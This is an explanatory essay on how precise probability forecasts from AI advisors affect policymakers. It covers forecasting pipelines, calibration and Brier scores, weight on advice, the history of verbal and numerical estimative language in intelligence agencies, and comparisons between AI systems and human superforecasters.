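# How precise probabilities from AI advisors change policymaker deliberation

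## What a probability forecast is and how its influence is measured

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 100%. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades. Language models now make them about political and economic events, and the best models do so roughly as well as the best human forecasters. The models give their answers as exact percentages. A minister or a general can get a forecast in minutes for a few dollars.

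The accuracy of a probability forecast is a separate question from how it affects the recipient's thinking. The usual worries are what researchers call false confidence, anchoring and deference: officials become surer than they should be, shift their other judgments towards the number, or adopt it instead of judging for themselves. All three are easy to confuse with sensibly learning from advice.

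Suppose an official in a foreign ministry thinks there is a 60% chance that a ceasefire will collapse within 90 days. She consults an AI advisor, meaning an AI system that gives a forecast to a person who makes the final decision. Its forecast is 37%.

### Where the 37% comes from

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that takes it through a research routine. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) asked one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After two minutes, the program had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five, it returned a probability of 7%, with a page of reasons and 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10%.

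*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such routine. At each step, the model updates a short written summary containing a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. It then chooses whether to run a search, open a page, query a database, or submit an answer. The loop runs for at most ten steps. Murphy's program repeats the loop five times and averages the results.

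The repetition matters because the estimate in a single run can shift widely. One of Murphy's test questions asked whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Every run started at 50%. One dropped to 5% after a search suggested that renamings usually fail, jumped to 65% when the model found the presidential order, and stayed there through several inconclusive searches. It finished at 28% after the model considered that the site uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand. The five runs averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The site did not make the change, so the outlying 28% forecast was more accurate than the average.

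Developers disagree about how to combine several runs into one number. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses a supervisor model to look for disagreements between the runs and search again to settle them. A statistical correction then moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. They may give 60% to an event that deserves 85%. Murphy found in preliminary tests that a supervisor model did worse than a plain average.

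The forecaster in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) combines three estimates: an outside view (how often events of this kind happen), an inside view (the particulars of the case) and a contrarian view. Suppose that for the ceasefire these come to 20%, 35% and 60%. The program averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds are 0.25, 0.54 and 1.5, their average on the logarithmic scale is 0.59, and odds of 0.59 are a probability of 37%. A plain average of the same three estimates is 38%. (In that system a further step criticizes the combined figure, and another may adjust it before the final answer.)

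The official may type the question herself and read the answer on a screen, as Alexander did, or she may get the number through staff. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, describe preparing forecasts for policymakers as one of the intelligence analyst's main functions, and they want forecasting methods added to the techniques analysts already use. An analyst who stands between the system and the official can round the 37%, put it into words, attach a warning or omit the number. An official who gets the number directly sees exactly what the system printed, but she may not have done any of the thinking behind it. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of a forecast's value often comes from this thinking.

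On either route, somebody still has to decide. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, told a conference panel that she wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with people exercising judgment and taking responsibility from there (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

### Precision and accuracy

Precision is how finely a forecaster states a probability. "37%" is more precise than "30 to 45%", which is more precise than "unlikely". Intelligence agencies have official scales that assign numerical ranges to such words, but many experts use looser language. On the same Harvard panel, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters since the 1980s, complained of phrases like "a distinct possibility". Such a phrase can mean anything from 20% to 80%, so a forecast that uses it can hardly ever turn out wrong.

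The AI advisor could just as easily have given a more precise figure, such as 37.4%, but the official could not tell from the extra digit whether the estimate was accurate. Accuracy can be judged only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses. His judgment may have been poor, or he may have been unlucky. Likewise, if an AI advisor gives a ceasefire a 37% chance of collapsing and it collapses, that does not show the forecast was wrong, because events with a 37% chance should happen more than one time in three.

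The remedy is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Friedman measured calibration in surveys of 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 judgments. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. About 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. Nobody in the study received advice from a machine, and the surveys captured quick intuitions, not finished staff work. The findings still bear on the official's first estimate of 60%, which is not a neutral baseline for judging whether the AI advisor led her astray.

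If 30% of ceasefires collapse within 90 days, a forecaster who gives each one a 30% chance of collapsing in that time is perfectly calibrated but little help to anyone deciding where to send monitors. Tetlock therefore pairs calibration with resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

The Brier score takes both into account. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The AI advisor's score is (0.37 − 0)² = 0.137 if the ceasefire holds and (0.37 − 1)² = 0.397 if it collapses. The last column of the table averages the scores over 100 similar ceasefires, of which 37 collapse.

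| Stated chance of collapse | Score if it holds | Score if it collapses | Average over 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.137 | 0.397 | 0.233 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.286 |

If a collapse occurs, the official's 60% scores better than the AI advisor's 37%, and she may well remember that. Over the 100 cases, however, 37% scores better than any other single number would have. Statisticians call this kind of score strictly proper, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result only by stating what they really believe. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.250, only slightly worse than the 0.233 for 37%, so on uncertain questions even an ideal forecast looks unimpressive by this measure.

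Some papers instead add the squared gaps for both outcomes, collapse and no collapse, which doubles every figure above and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Others report a Brier Index, which Murphy gives as 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). On this index, perfect forecasts score 100 and constant answers of 50% score 50. Harford puts the typical human "superforecaster", one of the small group with exceptional records, at 68.9. Someone who gave a probability of 68.9% to each event on a list would get the same score if all the events happened.

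### How good is the basis for the number?

The official might also reasonably ask how much evidence the AI advisor has for its estimate. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) distinguish the probability of an event from analytic confidence, the soundness of the basis for estimating it. In their example, an analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have made a rigorous study that shows an even race, or may know nothing about the election.

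They divide analytic confidence into three parts, all of which apply to the ceasefire case. Reliability of available evidence concerns whether the 37% draws on reports from monitors on the ground or only on how often ceasefires fail in general. The range of reasonable opinion would be narrow if repeated runs of the forecaster gave 35 to 39%, and wide if they gave 15 to 60%. Responsiveness to new information is how much another week of collection, or the next round of talks, could move the figure.

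Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the basis for a probability matters because officials can often wait for more information and have to justify what they do. They acknowledge that in classical decision theory, a well-founded 37% and a speculative 37% call for the same choice if the official has to choose now. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a Syrian reactor was surely part of a weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence because he could not find the program's other parts. Bush decided not to strike. Waiting carried little risk, since analysts thought the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material. By spring 2011, by contrast, intelligence officials had run out of ways to learn more about the compound in Abbottabad where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance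 that he was there at 95%, the agency's deputy director put it at 60%, and President Obama ordered the raid despite the disagreement.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also ran an experiment with 223 national security professionals at the US National War College. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free hostages when there was a 60% or 75% chance that they were in the compound. The researchers varied each part of analytic confidence separately, and each influenced how participants judged the proposals. So officials can take in both a probability and a statement about its basis, at least in a short written scenario with human analysts as the source. An AI advisor may not give both. Murphy's program keeps a confidence level in its working summary but submits only the probability.

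### Measuring how far advice moves someone

Suppose the official reads the forecast and revises her estimate from 60% to 50%. Psychologists express the size of that move as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Here it is (50 − 60) / (37 − 60) = −10 / −23 = 0.43, so she moved 43% of the way from her original 60% to the AI advisor's 37%. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 60% and 1 if she had adopted the advisor's figure.

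That would be a fairly typical response. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, which would take the official to 51%. The weight rose with the advisor's apparent quality, from 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice to 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The true average may be somewhat lower, because the pattern of results suggested that some studies with low weights were missing. In most of these experiments, individuals estimated things like rental prices or coffee sales, so 0.39 is a benchmark for advice-taking in general and does not show what officials do with AI forecasts.

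No single weight is correct in every case. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates gives the advice a weight of 0.5, and by that standard people usually weight advice too lightly. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who weights each source by how reliable she believes it is. In that model, the official's weight of 0.43 implies that she considers the AI advisor about three-quarters as reliable as herself. She has moved too little if the advisor's record is much better than hers, and perhaps too much if it has no record on ceasefires. In the paper's forecasting experiment, 69 online participants played a city manager and kept about a third of the weight on their first judgment when they had recommendations from two AI sources.

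The formula gives odd results in some cases. If the official reacts against the advice and moves up to 62%, her weight is negative, and if she overshoots to 30%, it is 1.3. When the first estimate is already close to the advice, the weight is nearly meaningless, because for someone who starts at 39%, moving one point towards 37% changes it by 0.5.

The average weight given to advice also doesn't show how individuals responded. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and treated ignoring the advice, adopting it and compromising as separate choices. Compromise was the most common overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. If six out of ten officials stay at 60% and four adopt the AI advisor's forecast of 37%, the average weight is 0.4 even though none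 of them compromised.

### False confidence, anchoring and deference

False confidence means trusting an estimate, or a decision based on it, more than its evidence or track record warrants. The official would have false confidence if she treated the 37% as the product of deep study when the system had found only three news stories and a base rate.

Anchoring is the effect a number has on later judgments beyond what the information in it justifies. A competent forecast is a reason to change an estimate, so her move from 60% to 50% is not in itself anchoring. But suppose an aide then tells her that the 37% forecast was for a different ceasefire, and she raises her estimate only to 55%. If she has learned nothing else, the remaining five-point difference from her original 60% is anchoring.

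Deference is adopting an advisor's judgment in place of one's own. An official who defers fully to an AI advisor will have a weight of 1, but so will an official who checks the advisor's evidence and comes to agree. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs more information, such as whether the official also adopts the figure when the reasoning behind it contains an obvious mistake.

A forecast can change an official's estimate and create false confidence, but either effect can occur without the other. One official puts 37% in her memo because she has nothing better, marks it as low confidence and asks for a second assessment before anyone acts. Her weight on advice is 1, but she has no false confidence. Another reads the same forecast, finds its reasons weak, and becomes more confident in his own estimate of 60%. His weight on advice is 0, so a study that recorded only his estimates would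 count him as unaffected. His reaction is plausible. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking, cites earlier research in which people's confidence in their final decision rose after advice whether or not they took it. His added confidence may be justified if he found a real flaw in the forecast, but if he only read an opposing number and dismissed it, he has false confidence in his own estimate rather than the AI's.

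## Words and numbers in intelligence estimates

Intelligence analysts gave officials probability forecasts long before machines could, nearly always in words. American intelligence officers have argued since the 1960s about whether to use numbers instead. Most of their objections to numbers from human analysts also apply to a precise probability from an AI advisor, such as 37%.

### A "serious possibility"

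In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates finished a report on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office, what odds the phrase meant. Kent replied that they were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The answer jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

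Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the phrase, what they had meant by it. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate. Kent told the story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing only on wording.

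Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to tie the phrases to numbers. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but soon decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. Their second table had only five steps. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Kent wanted to keep the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and similar phrases. He used numbers to define the words and did not ask analysts to write precise figures such as "37%".

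Some colleagues resisted even this. Kent called them "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". One poet accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Kent thought their best argument was that many readers were poets too, and would miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer conveyed it. A few copies of the table went up on office walls, but Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

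### The official scales

The US agencies eventually adopted a scale much like Kent's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who state a likelihood must choose from seven steps, each with a percentage band. The table compares these steps with Kent's and with an older scale from Britain's Defence Intelligence, taken from Ho, Budescu and colleagues' *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015).

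| US scale, Directive 203 | Kent's proposal, 1964 | Older British scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Remote: under 10% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | (none) | Unlikely: 15–20% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Probably not: 20–40% | Realistic possibility: 25–50% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Chances about even: 40–60% | (none) |
| Likely: 55–80% | Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–70% |
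| Very likely: 80–95% | (none) | Very likely: 75–85% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: over 90% |

A 37% chance that a ceasefire will collapse is "unlikely" on the American scale but was a "realistic possibility" on an earlier British scale. An official who saw only the words might well conclude that the allies disagreed. The earlier British scale also had no term for 12% or 52%. Britain's agencies have since adopted a common "probability yardstick", which also attaches percentage ranges to a short list of phrases.

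It is less clear whether an American analyst may write "37%" on its own. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of the subject, reports that ODNI had proposed letting analysts choose between numbers and words. The final directive requires analysts to use "one of the following sets of terms" and lists percentages in a row beneath two rows of phrases. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) classes the directive among guidelines that instruct analysts to use words.

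In a memorandum quoted by Friedman and colleagues, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. DIA issued the memorandum three days after ODNI signed the directive. The agency's approved phrases range from "will not" to "will", with no numbers attached.

Since 2015, ODNI has made technical amendments to the directive's provisions on annual training and on the official who hears complaints about biased analysis. The scale appears to be unchanged in 2026. ODNI was working in March on a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

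### Why likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences

Under Directive 203, an analyst may write that a collapse is unlikely and that she has low confidence in this judgment because her sources are poor, but she must put the two statements in separate sentences.

The rule exists because readers easily confuse likelihood with analytic confidence. An official who reads "We have high confidence that the ceasefire is unlikely to collapse" could think that a collapse is almost impossible, when the analyst meant that strong evidence supports a 20 to 45% chance of one. An official could also read "We have low confidence that it will probably collapse" as a forecast that the ceasefire will hold. The National Intelligence University noted in a short research paper that senior officials' questions revealed this kind of confusion when assessments combined likelihood and confidence. The paper also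 found that guidance differed on how analysts should set confidence levels. Source quality always mattered most, but some guidance also included the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception.

The percentage bands do not express the analyst's confidence either, though they may appear to. "Unlikely" means a 20 to 45% chance whether the analyst has fifty good sources or none.

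### How differently people read the same phrase

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon what percentage chance each of 41 expressions meant. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common answer.

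Of the analysts, 99% put "almost certainly" within 10 points of 90%. "Probably" and "unlikely" also passed the test for agreement, but "possibly" failed, as did "serious possibility", the phrase used in the Yugoslavia estimate thirteen years earlier. The most common answer for "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, but only about half of each group answered within 10 points of their own group's figure. For most phrases, policy officers gave lower numbers than analysts. "Highly likely" typically meant 90% to an analyst and 80% to a policy officer, so a policy officer could read a warning as weaker than the analyst intended.

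Wark's standard was also generous. Two people who took "probably" to mean 65% and 85% would both have counted as agreeing.

Ho and colleagues used a finer method, based on 1980s work by the psychologists Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and others. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. The ratings for each phrase form a curve that peaks at the number that fits best. For "remote chance", the average peak was 23% (standard deviation 31 points), far above the 1 to 5% in Directive 203. For "almost certainly", it was about 84%, compared with 95 to 99% in the directive.

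The researchers then built a scale from the analysts' own usage, placing the boundary between neighboring phrases where the average curves crossed. When they tested it on 27 British analysts, 79% of the judgments fell inside the new bands, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British one. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

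Part of this improvement comes from the new scale's wider bands at the extremes, which are bound to capture more answers. The narrow official bands may match ordinary usage badly, but they let an analyst distinguish a 3% chance of war from a 15% chance, which an official would want to know.

Readers often interpret probability phrases differently from the official definitions, even when they have a table of those definitions. In another part of the research, members of the public in Britain and Australia read sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as more than 90%, and could consult the panel's table as they read. Only 27% of the British readers' best estimates and 25% of the Australians' fell within the official ranges. Ranges based on how Americans used the same phrases captured between 40 and 50% of the estimates.

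An international study led by Budescu in 2014 found that readers came closer to the intended meaning of a probability phrase when its numerical range was printed beside it, and Ho and colleagues recommend this format. It also lets a writer narrow the range when the evidence allows, for example "very likely, between 90 and 95%". Some ambiguity remains even with numbers, since a reader can take "37%" as exact, as approximate, or as a minimum or maximum.

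These studies tested what people think a phrase means, mostly outside any real decision. The participants were analysts, members of the public and, in Wark's survey, policy officers, and none of them read a forecast from a machine.

### The case against numbers

The agencies' main complaint is that numbers imply evidence that does not exist. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate said that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Intelligence questions often concern a foreign government's closely guarded secrets, or decisions it has not yet made. Kent thought the Soviet leaders might not have decided about Yugoslavia when his office wrote its estimate. An analyst has little basis for choosing 37% over 32% on such a question.

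Another worry is that a number will be separated from its caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office included warnings in the text but feared that someone would circulate the tables without them, so it overprinted the tables in red with an order not to use them without the cautionary passages. A single percentage is even easier to detach from its caveats than a table. The illusions-of-rigor thesis is the broader claim that numbers make judgments look better founded than they are. Friedman and colleagues' experiments with national security professionals contradict it.

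Another objection is that analysts do not think in numbers and so express their judgments less fluently in percentages. There is some evidence for this. Friedman and colleagues found that people who put their own estimates into numbers expressed more unjustified certainty, especially if they were poor forecasters to begin with. But a 1975 CIA handbook reported that analysts used to verbal expressions switched to numbers fairly easily. Of the 303 people who returned Wark's questionnaire, only one thought that none of the phrases had a numerical equivalent, though people who disliked the idea may not have returned it. The objection has little force against an AI forecaster, which routinely produces percentages.

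DIA had tried percentages long before it rejected them. In the mid-1970s senior Pentagon officials were complaining about vague estimates, and DIA's leaders reasoned that if weather forecasters could use numbers, so could their analysts. In January 1976, as Marchio recounts, the agency began rating judgments in some of its reports with a percentage for the probability that the judgment was right and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources.

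DIA then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages and felt they increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgment. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main series of reports.

The readers trusted the estimates more, and they had little interest in the rating that might have helped them see when to trust an estimate less. Supporters of numbers could call this a success, but it is also close to what the critics feared. The readers' greater confidence may have been justified if the percentages were accurate, but Don Mathis, an analyst who worked on the reports, recalled that the agency did not consistently track how its judgments turned out. The survey is also weak evidence, because only 17% of the readers replied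 and they were describing their own reactions.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio thinks it ended largely because the officials who had pushed for it left. Some analysts had also warned that the percentages suggested a precision that neither the data nor an analyst's hunch could justify. Demand was limited too. A study published in 1977 drew on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, and none of them mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow.

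### What vague words allow

Those on the mathematicians' side reply that vague words mislead too, in ways that are harder to notice. Research cited by Ho and colleagues shows that people interpret probability phrases to fit the conclusions they expect or prefer. A minister who has staked her reputation on a ceasefire can take "a realistic possibility of collapse" to mean a small risk, while a colleague who always opposed it takes the phrase as a serious warning. They may leave the meeting without realizing that they disagree about the odds.

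Tetlock complained that vague words also protect the writer. Kent thought that analysts, "consciously or subconsciously", looked for expressions that seemed definite but would absolve them of responsibility. The analysts who wrote "serious possibility" could have defended the phrase whether or not the Soviet bloc invaded. Percentages offer much less protection, because anyone can compare a long run of them with events. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged ODNI to attach numerical probabilities to forecasts whenever possible, partly because analysts could not otherwise judge their accuracy over time.

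The mathematicians also have a good answer to the complaint about thin evidence. An analyst who writes "unlikely" because her sources are poor makes her estimate vaguer without telling the reader that the sources are poor. She can say so in a confidence statement, which she can attach to a number as easily as to a word.

Words can mislead even when everyone agrees on the numbers they stand for. Kent noticed that his own table would have an analyst call a 30% chance of something important "improbable", which sounds much more dismissive than she intends. The AI advisor's 37% chance of renewed fighting would have the same problem. An official might stop reading at "unlikely", but she would probably plan for a better than one-in-three chance.

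### When a language model chooses the words

An AI advisor can also report its forecast in words, because the official asked for a written briefing or the developer wanted to avoid false precision. A language model may not use those words as people do.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 language models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for the probability that each conveyed. They repeated every question ten times and compared the answers with human norms drawn from 20 older studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and were almost exactly right on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the others somewhat higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. (The human average is itself misleading,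 because some people take the word to mean almost no chance and others about 50%.)

If a model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than officials do, an official who is told that a collapse is unlikely will think the risk is lower than the model estimated. This gap between model and reader may be larger for negative phrases such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but the difference averaged only about two percentage points and the evidence for it was weak.

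The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase represented. On average, the second number from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was within 4.5 points of the original. Four models, all small, were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than if they had answered 50% every time. A small model that puts a better system's 37% estimate into words could therefore distort it badly.

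These results come from isolated words and a single form of instruction, and newer models have replaced the best ones tested. The human norms also predate language models by decades, so part of the gap could reflect changes in how people use the words. A developer could reduce the problem by having the model follow a fixed scale, such as the one in Directive 203, and print the percentage beside each phrase.

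The mismatch could affect a forecast even when the official receives only a number. An AI advisor that searches for evidence will find reports in which human analysts have written "unlikely" or "possible". If it gives those words higher probabilities than the analysts meant, its own estimate may be too high. Petridis and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models gave the same word a higher probability when they rated the claim attached to it as true. This bias was much larger in the models than in people.

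## How much precision an AI forecast can justify

An official who relies on the AI advisor's 37% forecast has false confidence only if she trusts the number more than she should. How much she should trust it depends on the advisor's accuracy, the kind of question, and whether a few percentage points would change what she does.

### What rounding costs

Suppose the true chance that the ceasefire collapses is p and the forecaster states q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the ceasefire collapses, which has probability p, and q² if it holds, which has probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

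p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. Because the error is squared, small errors add very little to the score. If the true chance is 37% and the advisor reports 40%, the penalty is 0.03² = 0.0009, on top of an unavoidable 0.233. Rounding every forecast to the nearest ten points adds about 0.0008 on average and at most 0.0025.

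The Brier score is a poor guide to the cost of errors in small probabilities. An advisor that reports 1% when the true chance is 0.1% incurs a penalty of only 0.00008. But if the event is an attack on a port that would do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million at 0.1% and $100 million at 1%. A government that believed the higher figure could justify spending ten times too much on prevention.

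| True chance | Stated chance | Added to expected Brier score | Expected loss, as a multiple of the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 40% | 0.0009 | 1.08 |
| 37% | 32.5% (midpoint of "unlikely" in Directive 203) | 0.0020 | 0.88 |
| 37% | 60% | 0.0529 | 1.62 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 10 |

A difference of a few percentage points seldom matters in the middle of the scale. If an official would evacuate her staff at 38% but not at 37%, a forecast that is off by one point does little harm, because evacuating and staying are about equally good near that threshold.

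### Evidence from human forecasters

The formula gives the loss in accuracy from rounding a correct probability. Real forecasters make mistakes, and rounding could help an overconfident one by changing 99% to 93%. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

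The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for example, every forecast between 67 and 100% became 83.3%. They then recalculated the Brier scores for each question and expressed the loss of accuracy as a percentage of the original score. Three categories represent low, moderate and high confidence, while two represent phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that something is probably true.

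| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Loss with Directive 203's seven phrases | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Replacing the numbers with categories reduced average accuracy for every group on every scale, so the numbers contained information that the categories left out. With the official American phrases, though, most forecasters lost very little accuracy. A loss of 0.7% on a score of 0.153 is about 0.001, roughly the loss from reporting 40% instead of 37%.

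The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were often close to zero. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that does not happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.005, which is about fifty times worse but still excellent. The superforecasters' median loss with the official phrases was 1.7%.

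Most of the accuracy superforecasters lost through rounding was at the ends of the scale. Rounding into seven equal categories worsened their scores by an average of 86% for forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, but by only 7% for forecasts between 29% and 42%, where the ceasefire forecast falls. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, presumably because many people had been overconfident.

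The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results apply well to a 90-day ceasefire question. Friedman and colleagues excluded the easiest forecasts, those near 0 or 100% made in the last two weeks, and split the rest into three equal groups by time horizon. The losses were broadly similar in all three. No tournament question took many years to resolve, so the study does not support a precise forecast for 2050.

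The researchers also looked for the smallest number of equal categories to which a forecaster's probabilities could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was about 11, which makes each category about nine percentage points wide. This estimate is conservative, since a larger sample would reveal smaller losses. But about three-quarters of all the forecasts were multiples of five, so the data provide little evidence on whether 37% is more accurate than 35%. Forecasters who answered more questions, worked in teams or had taken an hour's training could make finer distinctions. Education and skill with numbers made little difference.

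These findings concern the information in human forecasts. The study did not test how readers use that information, and more information does not always lead to better choices. In one experiment on loan decisions, people made better decisions with coarser signals.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

If AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters, their forecasts may justify similar precision. The best-known test of this is ForecastBench, which takes some questions from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. Cassi's system also ranked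 above the superforecasters on the market questions, the first time an AI company's system had done so.

The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if its system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values for the other two companies were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest human lead.

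Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with little updating. They normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and they do better in teams than individually. The Institute used a statistical adjustment to compare their 2024 predictions with AI systems' answers to later questions. The company also complained that some "market questions" were really about sports or weather records. In an earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it reported a forecaster's objection that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by luck.

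Good Judgment's other main objection was that AI forecasters may copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A copied price can be a good forecast, but an official who sees 37% from the AI advisor and 38% on a prediction market may wrongly think that two independent sources agree.

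The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its point about the 2024 baseline is sound, and the Institute acknowledges the problem too. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, in the same season. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus gave the professionals three days per question and let them read and discuss one another's forecasts, but hid those forecasts from the bots.

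*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). A team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the other team gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points, which means that where the professionals gave the eventual outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 41%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the bots would give it 49.9%. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but no longer is.

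The tie was between teams, but an official may be using a single system. Professionals took the top four individual places in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12 points. In the spring, the bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and slightly better on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

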